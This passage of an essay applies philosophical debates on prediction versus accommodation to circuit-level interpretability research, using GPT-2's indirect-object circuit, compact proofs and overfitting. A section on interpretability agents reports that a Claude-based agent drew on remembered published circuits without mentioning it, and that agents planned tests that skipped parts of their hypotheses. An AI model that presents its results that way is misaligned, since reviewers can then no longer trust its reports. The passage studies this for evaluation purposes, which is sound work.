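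Applied naively, Bayes's rule seems to imply that only predictions can support a hypothesis. If a judge already knows that a result occurred, she gives it a probability of 1 with or without the hypothesis, so the rule leaves her probability for the hypothesis unchanged. General relativity would then get no support from Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had measured before the theory existed. Clark Glymour raised this difficulty, known as the problem of old evidence, in 1980.

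Howson proposed calculating with the probabilities the judge would have if she did not know the result. Mercury's orbit then supports general relativity again, but it is sometimes unclear what those probabilities would be. An analyst who thought of her circuit hypothesis only because of certain ablation results cannot easily say how probable she would have found it without them. This is a reason to distrust any precise number for the support, but it doesn't show that the support is zero.

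### A judge who is unsure of the methods

In 2003, Roger White defended a strong version of predictivism that avoids Giere's mistake. He argued that a theory may imply the data because the theorist designed it to, or because her way of choosing theories is good at finding true ones, as a good archer tends to hit the target. If she did not design the theory to fit, its success is evidence that her methods are reliable, but if she did, the design already explains the success.

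Most philosophers would accept this as a case for weak predictivism. White makes the stronger claim that the advantage remains even for a judge who has all the scientific community's evidence and background knowledge. Such a judge may still be unsure how reliable the community's methods are, because no one can fully tell how accurate its instruments are or how sound its principles for weighing evidence are. A successful prediction gives her some evidence about both.

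White's description fits interpretability well. A reader could go through every notebook from a circuit study, rerun all the code, and still not know how often activation patching leads to a true account of a mechanism. If the study then correctly predicts an unexpected failure, the reader has some reason to trust its methods more.

But this probably does not make prediction better *in itself*. The success matters because it indicates that the methods are reliable, and a judge who already knew how reliable they were would learn nothing more from the order of hypothesis and evidence. White's judge knows everything except how reliable the methods are. Prediction is therefore a sign of reliability, which is all that weak predictivism requires.

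A researcher can also measure her method's reliability more directly, by running it on networks whose mechanisms she built by hand and counting how often it gives the right answer. After a hundred such trials, one more successful prediction should hardly change her estimate. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited* (2013), Worrall similarly denies that Patrick Maher's well-known example of someone who correctly forecasts 99 coin tosses shows that the order of hypothesis and evidence matters in any scientifically significant way.

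White's view also faces Leplin's objection that a theorist's intentions should not matter. Barnes notes that scientists usually cannot find out what a theorist intended and seem to assess theories anyway, but this is better evidence that the information is hard to get than that it is irrelevant. A referee who learned that an analyst had tried 200 circuits would be right to lower her confidence, even if the paper never mentioned it.

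### What scientists have done

Some philosophers have looked for an answer in the history of science. The most disputed case is the periodic table. Dmitri Mendeleev arranged the known elements so that their properties recurred in a regular pattern, left gaps for undiscovered elements, and predicted their properties. Chemists later discovered several of these elements. The historian Stephen Brush argued in 1996 that the predictions helped persuade chemists to accept the table because they came before the discoveries. He had found no such effect in the reception of general relativity's prediction about the bending of starlight, or in the revival of big bang cosmology.

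Eric Scerri and Worrall disputed his reading in 2001 after studying in detail how chemists assessed Mendeleev's work. They denied that the timing was important and argued that the episode supports Worrall's criterion, which depends on whether anyone needed the evidence to construct the theory.

The dispute is about how chemists judged the forecasts. They may have overrated them, as Mill would have expected, or they may have had a good reason other than timing to value them, such as that a successful forecast showed Mendeleev had not adjusted the table to fit. The history would be some evidence for strong predictivism if chemists judged well and had no other reason to prefer the forecasts, but both conditions are hard to establish from the record.

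Even the basic facts of such cases can be hard to settle. Giere and Worrall both studied the Fresnel prize and, as Mayo points out, reached opposite conclusions. Giere thinks the judges gave less weight to the straight-edge pattern than to the bright spot, because Fresnel had used the pattern. Worrall thinks they gave it more weight and that Fresnel had not used it in the relevant sense. The judges' report mentions 125 measurements at a straight edge, 115 of which differed from the theory by no more than a hundredth of a millimeter.

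Mayo suggests that this closeness impressed the judges because they would have expected larger differences more often if Fresnel had been wrong. On her account, their reasoning did not depend on when the measurements were made or what Fresnel had used them for.

### Severe tests

Mayo generalizes this reasoning by calling a test severe when a hypothesis would probably fail it if the hypothesis were false. This definition doesn't depend on whether the hypothesis or the evidence came first, so old data can provide a severe test, as with the class average. A new experiment can also be a weak test. Giere's example is repeating Fresnel's straight-edge experiment. The pattern was already known, so a false theory that fitted the earlier measurements would pass as easily as a true one.

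The history of a hypothesis can still affect the severity of a test. Mayo discusses a study that compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail-biting. With so many pairs, some were likely to show a strong correlation by chance. An investigator who searches the results for a strong correlation and then proposes a hypothesis about it has not tested that hypothesis severely. The test would have been more severe if she had named that pair beforehand and looked at no others, because a false hypothesis would have had fewer chances to succeed. The number of chances makes the difference here, rather than the order itself. Rubin (2025) lists data dredging and selective reporting among the practices that weaken a test in this way.

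Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober objected that Mayo defines severity differently in this case than for the class average. She conceded that there are two versions but argued that they express a single conception. The objection matters in practice because the severity of a test depends on which procedure we consider. The correlation between weaning and nail-biting may look impressive as a test of one hypothesis, but much less so as the result of a search through hundreds.

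Prediction can also introduce bias, because even if the theorist doesn't know the result in advance, the experimenter often knows what the theorist expects. Mayo quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on this point, and *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* (Dellsén, 2021) builds on it to argue that scientists are less likely to have manipulated or fabricated data they gathered before there was a hypothesis to protect. In circuit research, an analyst who has announced a prediction might, without any dishonesty, keep changing the ablation method until the predicted effect appears.

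Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, apply severe testing to interpretability. They want researchers to ask how likely their method would be to show that a hypothesized mechanism is absent if it were absent. The predictions should differ from those expected from a reasonable baseline, such as an untrained model, and researchers should check whether another plausible mechanism would produce the same results. They should also try the method on systems whose design they know, to see whether it can reject a false account.

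In the study of GPT-2 small, the errors with doubled names test the three-step algorithm better than the circuit's score on its original templates does, although a second "Mary" might also disturb some other mechanism. Reversing the signals about the repeated name is a more severe test of what the four directing heads do. If those heads carried no information about the name or its position, the model would be unlikely to switch to "John" so decisively. The result would be nearly as informative if Wang and colleagues had found it by accident before they had a hypothesis, because few other accounts of those heads would make it likely.

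### Explanations turned into proofs

Researchers can have a complete description of a neural network, but not of the solar system. The weights determine what the network computes for every possible input, so researchers could in principle prove some claims about its behavior mathematically, without weighing evidence from samples.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe a way of doing this called compact proofs. Researchers write a program, the verifier, that takes the network's weights and a proposed explanation of how the network works, and returns a lower bound on the network's accuracy over a stated set of inputs. A good explanation makes the bound tight, meaning close to the true accuracy, and the proof compact, meaning it requires little computation.

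A small network that reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest has 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. A brute-force proof runs the network on all of them, which gives the exact accuracy but takes a lot of computation and uses no insight into the mechanism. Someone might instead propose that the network attends mostly to the largest number and copies it. A verifier can then use the weights to check how strongly each number attracts attention compared with smaller ones, and how strongly the network copies each number. The verifier then calculates how much the leftover attention to smaller numbers could distort the output in the worst case. A few thousand such checks can yield a bound that covers all 16.8 million inputs.

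The bound holds whether the researchers proposed the explanation before running the network or after studying it for a year. It also holds if they copied the explanation or found it by trying thousands. If the explanation is wrong, the bound should be loose, perhaps zero, but it will still be true. White's judge could learn nothing from the order except whether the verifier and the computer work correctly.

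The proof bounds the network's accuracy only on the stated inputs, and it does not directly prove that the explanation describes the mechanism correctly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that more faithful explanations yield tighter bounds and proofs that require less computation, so a tight and compact proof is good evidence for an explanation.

The early proofs covered small transformers trained on narrow mathematical tasks, such as finding the largest of a few numbers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi wrote in 2025 that nobody knew how to get informative bounds for much larger models. Checking every input is infeasible for these models. GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows more than 10⁷⁰ different 15-token prompts. Explanations also help less, because large networks appear to store many features in overlapping patterns of activation, called superposition, so each feature interferes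 slightly with the others. This interference may mostly cancel out on typical inputs, but a proof has to allow for the worst case, where it all adds up, and this can make the bound too low to be useful.

Most circuit claims fall far short of this standard. Wang and colleagues measured averages over sampled sentences, left the MLP blocks in place without explaining them, and still had a gap of 13 percent between the circuit and the full model. A verifier would have to assume the worst about everything they left unexplained. Anyone judging such a claim must instead estimate how likely the researchers' methods were to pass a false hypothesis, and how they arrived at the hypothesis may be some of the best evidence for that estimate.

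## What a successful prediction shows about how the hypothesis was reached

Weak predictivists treat a successful prediction as a sign of some other merit, but they disagree about what that merit is. Several think it lies in the method that produced the hypothesis or the judgment of the person who proposed it. Barnes gives the example of a client who knows little about finance and must choose between two advisers. Both can explain the last five years of price changes, but only one gave his explanation beforehand. Many people would choose him, because his success suggests that he knows how to find good explanations.

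### Ninety-nine coin tosses

In *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, Maher (1988) describes two people who make the same claim about 100 tosses of a coin that seems normal. The first person watches 99 tosses with random-looking results, then reads those results back and predicts heads for the 100th. The second person writes down all 100 results before the coin is tossed. Her first 99 predictions turn out to be right, and she too predicted heads for the 100th. The people Maher asked put the chance of heads on that toss at about one-half in the first case and close to one in the second.

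The same 99 tosses support the same claim in both cases. But anyone can read back a list, whereas 99 correct forecasts are strong evidence that the second person has some way of knowing how the coin will land. Maher expresses the advantage as an inequality:

P(H | M_H, E, not O) > P(H | M_H, E, O)

H is the hypothesis (the full list of 100 results), and E is the evidence (the first 99). M_H means that a certain method produced H, and O means that the method had E as an input. In words, H is more probable if the method produced it without E as an input.

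To prove this, Maher assumes for simplicity that the method is either completely reliable or no better than random. He first shows that getting E right without using it raises the probability that the method is reliable, and then that this raises the probability of H. Let r be the probability that the method is reliable, given everything the judge has learned. Let d be the probability that H is true if the method is random but got E right. Then:

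probability of H = r + (1 − r) × d

For the coin, d is one-half. Suppose the judge initially thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that a given person can foresee coin tosses. If the person only reads back the results, r stays at one in a million and heads remains about 50 percent likely. If the person forecasts them correctly, the odds that the method is reliable are multiplied by 2⁹⁹, about 6 × 10²⁹, and r becomes practically 1.

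The advantage of prediction is therefore (1 − d) times the difference it makes to r. The advantage disappears if the judge already knows how reliable the method is, because r is then the same in both cases. Maher also describes odd cases in which prediction counts against the hypothesis. Suppose the experimenter tosses the coin 100 times in advance and asks for a forecast only when the last toss was tails. Anyone who knows this should expect a forecast of heads on that toss to be wrong, at least if the forecaster is guessing.

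Maher thinks chemists reasoned this way about the periodic table. They at first thought little of Mendeleev's method, which was to look for patterns among the elements. When John Newlands presented a pattern in 1866, someone asked him whether he had tried alphabetical order. Mendeleev's table of 1871 included 62 known elements, and he described three missing ones in detail. Chemists were skeptical until someone discovered the first, and after the second they expected the third. Maher argues that fitting 64 elements is hardly better evidence than fitting 62, so the chemists must have been impressed that Mendeleev had predicted the two new ones.

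But counting elements understates how much evidence the discoveries added. A new element with the properties Mendeleev described would have been improbable if his table were wrong, so each discovery was a severe test of the table itself. The chemists could have become more confident in the table for that reason, without concluding anything about his method.

Howson and Allan Franklin objected to Maher's whole argument. Syrjänen reports that they thought it stretches the notion of chance to "quite impossible lengths" to say that a particular attempt at theorizing has a definite chance of yielding a true theory. Nobody can rerun Mendeleev's attempt to order the elements and count how often it succeeds, as one can with someone's calls of a coin toss. The objection is weaker in circuit research, where an analyst can try the same procedure on many networks with known mechanisms.

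### Patterns and arbitrary lists

In 2001 Marc Lange changed one detail of Maher's story. In his version, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the first 99 tosses alternate strictly between heads and tails. One person predicts them beforehand, another only watches them, and both expect the pattern to continue. Whether we listen to the predictor or the observer then makes little or no difference to our confidence about the 100th toss.

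Lange concludes that the original contrast was not between prediction and accommodation. He explains it with Nelson Goodman's notion of an arbitrary conjunction, a set of claims in which establishing one gives no support to the others, such as that the sun is made of helium, that August 3, 2017 was a Thursday, and that 17 is a prime number. A random-looking list of tosses seems to be an arbitrary conjunction, so the first 99 results give no support to a claim about the last. If someone correctly forecasts them all, we suspect that the results are connected after all. With alternating tosses, we can see the pattern without a forecaster's success.

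Maher's formula gives the same result. Even someone with no special insight could predict the next toss from the pattern, so d is close to 1 and the advantage of prediction is close to zero.

Worrall objects that whether a conjunction seems arbitrary can depend on the theory one holds. A planet's recorded positions may look like an arbitrary list until one knows Kepler's laws, and with enough adjustments a theorist can find a pattern in almost anything. Lange's test therefore does not distinguish a theory that fits without adjustment from one that needed many adjustments. Syrjänen adds that if scientists can recognize an arbitrary conjunction directly, they do not need to ask whether anyone predicted the evidence.

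The distinction is still useful for reading a circuit study. Wang and colleagues assigned roles to 26 heads in GPT-2 small. If these were 26 separate claims, showing that one head copies names would be little evidence about whether another detects repetition. The three-step algorithm connects them, because a head that copies whichever name it attends to needs something to direct its attention to the right name. Evidence for one role therefore gives some support to the others, regardless of who proposed them or when.

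### The theorist's aim

White treats a successful prediction as evidence that the theorist's way of choosing theories is reliable. This reliability can explain why the theorist chose a theory that implies the data, though not why the theory implies them, which is a matter of logic.

Worrall replies with the example of a theorist who correctly forecasts nine earthquakes in a row. The natural conclusion is that she has a good theory of earthquakes. He sees no reason to infer first that she is good at choosing theories, and then that this theory is probably true. The nine successes would support the theory even if she had reached it through shaky assumptions.

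This seems right for the theory behind the forecasts, but a reader often has to judge other claims from the same source. Suppose an analyst describes what 100 heads do, and a reader tests the analyst's forecasts about ten of them and finds them correct. If the 100 descriptions are largely independent, the ten successes support the other 90 only by showing that the analyst's method works. The reader needs White's inference for those 90, and it is weaker the less the tested heads resemble the rest.

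### Fudged hypotheses

Peter Lipton argues that a theorist who is determined to accommodate a known result may "fudge" the theory, adding something that fits poorly with the rest of it or with what else is known. For example, some eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning substances release a material called phlogiston. When they learned that certain substances gain weight as they burn, some proposed that phlogiston has negative weight. A theorist who does not know about a result has no reason to fudge the theory to fit it.

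Lipton argues that a theory's history matters even though other scientists can examine the theory for a fudge, because they judge such things imperfectly. In his words, support for a theory is "translucent, not transparent". He thinks the problem is worst for complicated theories and hardly arises for simple generalizations.

Syrjänen doubts that fudging deceives many readers, and notes that Lipton gives no example in which it did. He also cites an editor in the recent debate in psychology and management research about hypothesizing after the results are known. The editor complained of contorted theories and of measures that did not match them, but said that these faults leave telltale signs and usually lead to rejection. Fudged hypotheses also tend to be narrow. A false claim about only women over 50 in one ethnic group is unlikely to mislead a whole field.

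This evidence is limited because editors can report only the fudges they noticed. It also comes from papers whose theories a reader can follow from beginning to end, while a circuit with thousands of connections is harder to assess.

Some possible fudges are easy to check, however. Researchers added backup heads to their explanation of the indirect-object circuit to account for why removing the name movers did so little damage. The explanation implies that particular heads contribute more to the right name once the name movers are gone, which a reader can measure. If they do, it hardly matters that the researchers added them after seeing the result.

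Syrjänen also argues that prediction has its own faults. When a team repeated 100 psychology studies, the surprising effects were among the least likely to replicate. He cites estimates that only about 20 percent of the effects cognitive psychologists test for are real, and about 9 percent of those social psychologists test for. If many researchers look for surprising effects and journals publish mainly the successes, many published successes will be due to chance. He concludes that neither prediction nor accommodation has a general advantage, and that larger samples and repeated studies would help more than a preference for either.

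### The grounds for an endorsement

Unlike the other accounts, Barnes's is about the grounds on which a scientist *endorses* a theory. He thinks how the theory was constructed is the wrong thing to examine, because someone might come up with a theory in a dream and later find excellent reasons to believe it. On his account, a result is a novel confirmation for a scientist if she publicly gave the theory a high probability without relying on observations of that result. The strength of her prediction increases with the strength of her endorsement.

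Barnes describes a judge who treats other scientists' opinions as evidence. When a competent scientist endorses a theory before the result is in, the judge infers that the scientist has background beliefs that support it, which makes the theory somewhat more credible. If the prediction then succeeds, the result also supports those background beliefs, and through them the theory. A scientist who needed the result to endorse the theory gives the judge less reason to believe that she has other good grounds for it.

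John Harker objects, as Syrjänen explains it, that this argument depends entirely on trust in the scientist. If a trustworthy scientist is more confident in a theory than the judge is, the judge should infer that the scientist has additional reasons, even if some of the scientist's confidence rests on evidence the theory was built to fit. Clark Glymour also points out that scientists have often endorsed theories on evidence that later seemed insufficient, so an early endorsement may be a sign of overconfidence.

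Harker's objection shows that endorsement alone cannot explain an advantage for prediction. But Barnes's question about grounds is still worth asking an analyst. Suppose she has found heads that respond to repeated names, and is therefore 90 percent confident that a second "Mary" will cause errors. If the errors appear, they support her account of those heads. If she is confident only because she has already seen the errors, seeing them again adds no support for that account.

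### When the reader can inspect the hypothesis

A successful prediction about a circuit provides two kinds of evidence. The result is evidence about the hypothesis, regardless of how the analyst arrived at that hypothesis. Her success in predicting the result is also evidence about her method, and only this second kind of evidence depends on whether the prediction came before the result.

A reader who can inspect the hypothesis directly may not need evidence about how the analyst reached it. Barnes's client would have less use for the advisers' histories if she could evaluate their investment strategies herself. Likewise, a reader who has the model's weights can check whether a head copies names, repeat the interventions, and test rival explanations on the same data. If these checks let her determine how well the evidence supports the hypothesis, learning that the analyst predicted some of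 that evidence should not change her mind.

Inspection works less well when nobody can tell why a model succeeds. Syrjänen accepts that prediction has an advantage in such cases, and gives climate modeling as an example. Scientists adjust parts of climate models to match past records, but the models are so complicated that scientists often cannot tell whether a good match reflects the right processes or errors that cancel out. If a model also succeeds with new data, that is some evidence that it will do well again, but Syrjänen considers the evidence weak because the reason for the success is still unknown.

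Circuit hypotheses vary widely in this respect. A person can follow the three-step algorithm and work out where it should fail. But if an automatic search returns a circuit of several thousand connections with no account of what they do, a reader, much like the climate scientists, can do little except test how well it performs on new inputs.

Even a perfectly readable hypothesis does not show which alternatives the analyst discarded. This matters because trying enough hypotheses will sometimes produce an impressive success by luck.

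### Ten correct forecasts and 999 unreported failures

Barnes illustrated the problem in 1996 with a person who correctly calls ten coin tosses in a row. Her success no longer suggests special insight once we learn that she was one of a large crowd who all tried, because with enough callers, someone is likely to succeed by chance.

The same reasoning applies to a method for explaining circuits. Suppose a reader gives the method a one-in-ten chance of being reliable. It produces a hypothesis that makes ten yes-or-no forecasts about a model's behavior, and all ten are right. The calculation needs two assumptions:

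1. A reliable method always forecasts correctly.
2. An unreliable method guesses, with an independent one-half chance of being right each time.

A guesser then gets all ten right with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. By Bayes's rule, the probability that the method is reliable is now:

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/1,024) = 0.991

Ten successes have raised it from 10 percent to about 99 percent.

Now suppose that if the method is unreliable, someone used it to guess 1,000 hypotheses, tested each with ten forecasts, and reported one that passed. Assume also that the guesses are independent of each other, that a reliable method would still have produced a success to report, and that the reader hears nothing about failures. The probability that at least one of the 1,000 guesses passes is:

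1 − (1,023/1,024)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.62

The reader hears the same report as before, but her calculation is now:

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.62) = 0.15

The ten successes have raised the probability that the method is reliable only from 10 to about 15 percent.

| Hypotheses guessed | Chance that at least one passes | Probability that the method is reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 99% |
| 10 | 1% | 92% |
| 100 | 9% | 54% |
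| 1,000 | 62% | 15% |
| 10,000 | more than 99.9% | 10% |

With 10,000 guesses, a success is almost certain whether or not the method is reliable, so the reader learns practically nothing from the report. She could draw a stronger conclusion if she learned about the failures, because a method that produced 999 failures is not reliable in the sense assumed here, even though one of its hypotheses passed.

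The first result, 99 percent, also depends on the forecasts being hard to guess. If a person who knew nothing about the mechanism would have an 80 percent chance of getting each one right, ten successes would raise the probability of reliability only to 51 percent. Many forecasts about language models are this easy, since a model that has answered one kind of question correctly will usually do so again. If all ten forecasts depend on the same underlying fact, they may provide little more evidence than one would.

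The reader can recover most of the lost evidence by testing the reported hypothesis again. If ten new forecasts from it are just as hard to guess as the earlier ones and all are right, the probability of reliability rises from 15 percent to more than 99 percent. This works only if nobody selects among hypotheses again after seeing the new results. Preregistration, which means making a dated record of the forecasts and decision rules before the test, helps show that nobody did.

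None of these figures is the probability that the hypothesis describes the mechanism correctly, since a different mechanism could have led to the same ten results.

### Agents that propose circuit hypotheses

Barnes did not think that large numbers of guessers were a serious problem for science, because usually only a few scientists work on theories in any one area. Language-model agents, programs in which a model plans and carries out a multi-step task, make that assumption less reliable. They can propose and test circuit hypotheses far faster than people can, and their operators can rerun them whenever the first result is disappointing.

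In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 to work out what each component does in circuits from six published analyses. In every round, the agent read its latest results, listed three to five hypotheses and chose further experiments. It averaged 4.5 rounds per component, so it considered roughly 13 to 23 hypotheses, counting repeats, for each description it reported. The agent revised its hypotheses in light of its experiments, but a reader who sees only the final description can't tell how many alternatives came before it.

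The agent's descriptions often agreed with those of the human researchers, but a simpler system, which received one fixed batch of results and designed no experiments, did about as well. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence that the agent's method works than it would normally be. Haklay and colleagues then asked Claude about the indirect-object circuit, and it listed specific heads and their functions without running anything. It had not mentioned recognizing the task during the analysis. For another task, in which a model keeps track of objects in boxes, it could guess an algorithm similar to the published one. In Maher's terms, the evidence may have been an input to the method even though nobody supplied it.

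To test how much the agent relied on its experiments, they mixed the real results with randomly shuffled ones. Its accuracy on the indirect-object circuit fell substantially once more than 70 percent of the mixture was shuffled, so memory cannot explain all of its success. With less shuffling, its accuracy hardly changed, perhaps because the agent was relying on memory or because it could still recognize the real pattern through the noise.

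Repeated runs also gave different results. Haklay and colleagues measured how well the agent had grouped heads with similar functions by swapping the weights of pairs of heads and recording how much the model's output changed. A higher score means that heads are more interchangeable within their group than with heads in other groups. For a circuit that completes acronyms, the human researchers' grouping scored 0.16. The agent's best run scored 0.30, but its average was −0.02. Someone who saw only the best run would conclude that the agent had outperformed the experts. Haklay and colleagues reported both figures and suggest using the score to choose among runs. That is reasonable if someone then tests the chosen grouping on data that wasn't used to choose it.

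A better way to judge an agent's method is to try it on networks whose mechanisms are already known. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent called HyVE on 84 small circuits that researchers had trained to follow known programs. HyVE observes a component, proposes what it does and writes code to test the proposal. If the test refutes the proposal, HyVE tries another, up to a total of three. If all three fail, it keeps the last as a tentative explanation. Across four language models, the highest scores were 83 percent for identifying a circuit's overall task and 79 percent for classifying components. Measured rates like these can replace an invented one-in-ten prior.

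But the rates did not carry over well to a different kind of network. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at describing components and identifying tasks in the small circuits. When Khan and colleagues tried HyVE on a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model, Gemini described only one of ten components correctly and got seven wrong, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 got eight right. Howson and Franklin's objection applies here in a milder form. We can measure how often a method succeeds, but it is hard to know which cases are similar enough to the new one to count.

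A method can also produce correct answers without examining the mechanism. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the small circuits to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, without HyVE's fixed procedure. It identified the tasks as often as HyVE did, about 77 percent of the time. But it intervened on the network in only 15 of the 31 cases, and in four it worked out the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the network. If a forecast can be made from those examples alone, its success is not evidence that an agent can find mechanisms.

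An agent's report that a hypothesis passed a test is not conclusive either. One model proposed that a component detects spam by combining information from earlier words, then planned a test that ignored the part of the hypothesis about earlier words. Of the four models, GPT-5.4 planned the soundest tests, but only 52 percent of its attempts to run code succeeded. Khan and colleagues conclude that validation is the main obstacle, and they recommend keeping incomplete and failed experiments visible to human reviewers. An agent's log can provide this record with little effort if its operators also keep the logs of abandoned runs.

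## How freely a circuit hypothesis can be fitted

An analyst who keeps every log and reports every discarded hypothesis can still end up with a hypothesis that fits her data too well. Her measurements of a network's behavior depend partly on which prompts she happened to sample, so even a true account of the mechanism will rarely match them perfectly. If her hypothesis has enough adjustable parts, she can make it match chance features of the sample as well as the real pattern. This is overfitting, and Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, treat it as the key to the dispute over prediction.

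### Penny and Annie

Hitchcock and Sober imagine two scientists who end up with the same data. Penny Predictor builds her theory from the first part and then accurately predicts the rest. Annie Accommodator builds hers to fit all the data, which she has from the start. Hitchcock and Sober ask whose theory will do better on data that neither has seen.

Annie may have overfitted. Penny could have overfitted the first part too, but then her theory would probably have done badly on the rest, because the quirks of one sample seldom recur in the next. Her success is evidence that she balanced fit against simplicity. This check fails if the two parts share quirks, as two sets of prompts from the same templates may.

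To make the idea precise, Hitchcock and Sober use a result that the statistician Hirotugu Akaike published in 1973. A model, in this sense, is a family of hypotheses with adjustable parameters, such as all straight lines. Fitting the model means choosing the member that makes the data most probable. Extra parameters almost always improve the fit, so a flexible model's fit exaggerates how well it will predict. Akaike's correction, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it, is a subtraction:

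score = log-likelihood of the best-fitting member − number of adjustable parameters

The log-likelihood is the natural logarithm of the probability that this member assigns to the data. The score estimates how accurately the model will predict new data of the same kind.

Suppose someone measures a language model's error rate on 200 passages of different lengths and tries two ways of relating errors to length. The numbers are invented:

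| Model | Log-likelihood | Adjustable parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | −124 | 2 | −126 |
| Wavy curve | −121 | 8 | −129 |

The curve fits better than the line and makes the data about 20 times as probable. But to be worth including, each extra parameter has to raise the log-likelihood by at least 1, which means making the data at least 2.7 times as probable. The curve's six extra parameters raised the log-likelihood by only 3 in total, so the line has the higher score.

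The scores favor the line over the curve whether Penny or Annie proposed it, so Penny's having predicted half the data adds nothing. If both proposed the line, neither theory is favored. Prediction helps only when a reader cannot compare the scores because she does not know what the two theories were or how the scientists arrived at them. Penny's success is then a sign that her theory would have scored higher. Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation is a defective method only when scientists fail to guard against overfitting.

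An analyst can follow this advice after she has seen all her data, by counting the parameters and subtracting. But the score only estimates predictive accuracy, and the straight line might predict error rates very well without explaining why the network makes errors. *Model Selection*, a chapter on Akaike's criterion, also denies that any universal principle favors simpler hypotheses, and treats simplicity as a stand-in for background facts. One such fact in circuit research is that networks often contain backup components, so the smallest circuit that does a task may leave out parts that contribute to it.

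### The wavelength of sodium light

Data can fail to support a general idea even when they contain no noise to overfit. In the sodium-lamp example from Worrall, a physicist who already accepts the wave theory shines the lamp through two narrow slits and measures the bands on a screen. With a couple of idealizations, the theory implies:

λ = dX / √(X² + D²)

Here λ is the wavelength, d is the distance between the slits, D is the distance from the slits to the screen, and X is the distance from the central band to the next one. If the slits are 0.1 millimeters apart, the screen is 1 meter away and the bands are 5.89 millimeters apart, the wavelength is 589 nanometers.

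If the spacing had been different, she would have inferred a different wavelength, so the measurement cannot support the wave theory itself. It supports the completed theory only if there is other evidence for the core idea.

Worrall compares the physicist with a creationist who holds that God made the world in 4004 BC with fossil-like patterns already in the rocks. For someone who accepts this, each new fossil shows which patterns God chose, but it gives nobody else a reason to become a creationist. The physicist's inference has the same form, and is reasonable only because other evidence supported the wave theory.

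A core idea can gain that evidence in two ways. First, once the data have fixed the missing number, the completed theory may predict something else. The wavelength from the two-slit experiment implies a particular pattern for sodium light passing through a single slit, and that prediction could have turned out wrong. Second, a result may follow from the core idea with very little added. Seen from Earth, Mars sometimes appears to stop and move backward. Astronomers who put the Earth at the center had to add a smaller circle to Mars's orbit and choose its size and speed to match the observations. If the Earth and Mars both orbit the Sun, Mars will appear to move backward whenever the Earth overtakes it. Worrall counts this as a genuine prediction of Copernicus's theory, although people had known about the backward motion for centuries.

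Circuit researchers usually hypothesize that one small part of a network carries out a task by one mechanism, then search for that part. Rai and colleagues showed that a successful search may provide little evidence for this hypothesis. They chose two tasks that the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct handles with different circuits, adding numbers and recalling which object is in which box. The addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box questions, and the box circuit had a faithfulness of 0.12 on addition. When they ran the search on an even mixture of both tasks, it returned a single circuit with a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions, at least as good as the separate circuits on their own tasks.

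The search returns one circuit whether there is one mechanism or two, so someone who saw only the mixed circuit could have mistaken its scores for evidence of a single shared mechanism. About 98 percent of the mixed circuit's edges also occurred in at least one of the separate circuits, so it appears to combine the two mechanisms.

### The adjustable parts of a circuit study

Applying Akaike's correction to a circuit requires deciding what to count as an adjustable parameter. The straight line has two. In one common way of dividing up GPT-2 small, the network has 32,491 edges, and a search must decide whether to keep each one. There are more than 10⁵⁰⁰ ways to choose 200 of them. *Model Selection* points out that the danger of overfitting grows with the number of hypotheses available, but a search considers only a tiny fraction of these combinations. Keeping an edge is also a yes-or-no decision,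 not a continuous quantity like a slope, so subtracting 200 from the log-likelihood for a 200-edge circuit would have no clear justification.

The analyst also makes choices before and after the search, such as which prompts to use, and small changes in the prompts can matter. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing such things as the number of people in a sentence or the order of its parts. They then compared pairs of variants in three models. Each variant's circuit remained faithful on the other variant in only 43 of 136 comparisons. Only one of the two circuits did in 86, and neither did in 7.

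The researcher also chooses what replaces an ablated output, which metric to use and how many edges to keep. Even with a fixed circuit and metric, she can run the circuit with only the selected edges or with every connection leaving the selected components. Makou and colleagues found that keeping every connection raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points.

Analysts can also choose the rule for deciding which components are important. Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, studied Mamba, a family of language models that carry a compressed summary of the text forward instead of looking back at earlier tokens. A gate controls how strongly each token changes the summary, and it tends to open wide at boundaries such as the start of a text. In the largest Mamba-2 model they tested, they identified 254 heads whose gates responded specifically to the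 start, and disabling these heads badly damaged the model's predictions for the next few tokens. Selecting heads by overall activation instead gave an almost entirely different set, with only 13 heads in common, and disabling that set did at least as much damage. An analyst who had tried only one of these rules would have had good causal evidence for the circuit it selected, and could have mistaken it for the only one.

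Jiang and Zhang also preregistered a prediction that at least three of four other ways of measuring the phenomenon would pick out much the same units as their own, with an overlap above 0.4. Overlap is the number of shared units divided by the number in either set. The actual overlaps were between 0.07 and 0.15, so the choice of measurement largely determined which units were picked out.

The labels that analysts give to components may be the most flexible part of a circuit hypothesis. A head that attends to names could be copying them, comparing them or marking their positions, and nobody knows how many such descriptions an analyst could have written. Votsis's *Objectivity in Confirmation* quotes Hitchcock and Sober's remark that "Accommodation is easy" and Worrall's complaint that a theorist can build a system with the right consequences around any core idea. Tests of what a head does can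 rule out some labels, but finding a label that merely sounds right for the examples an analyst has looked at is not much of an achievement.

### One task, thousands of analyses

Even if nobody can count the adjustable parts of a circuit study, researchers can vary them and see how much the conclusion changes. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, August 2026) did this for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. The method comes from psychology and is called multiverse analysis. Researchers run every combination of defensible choices and report all the results.

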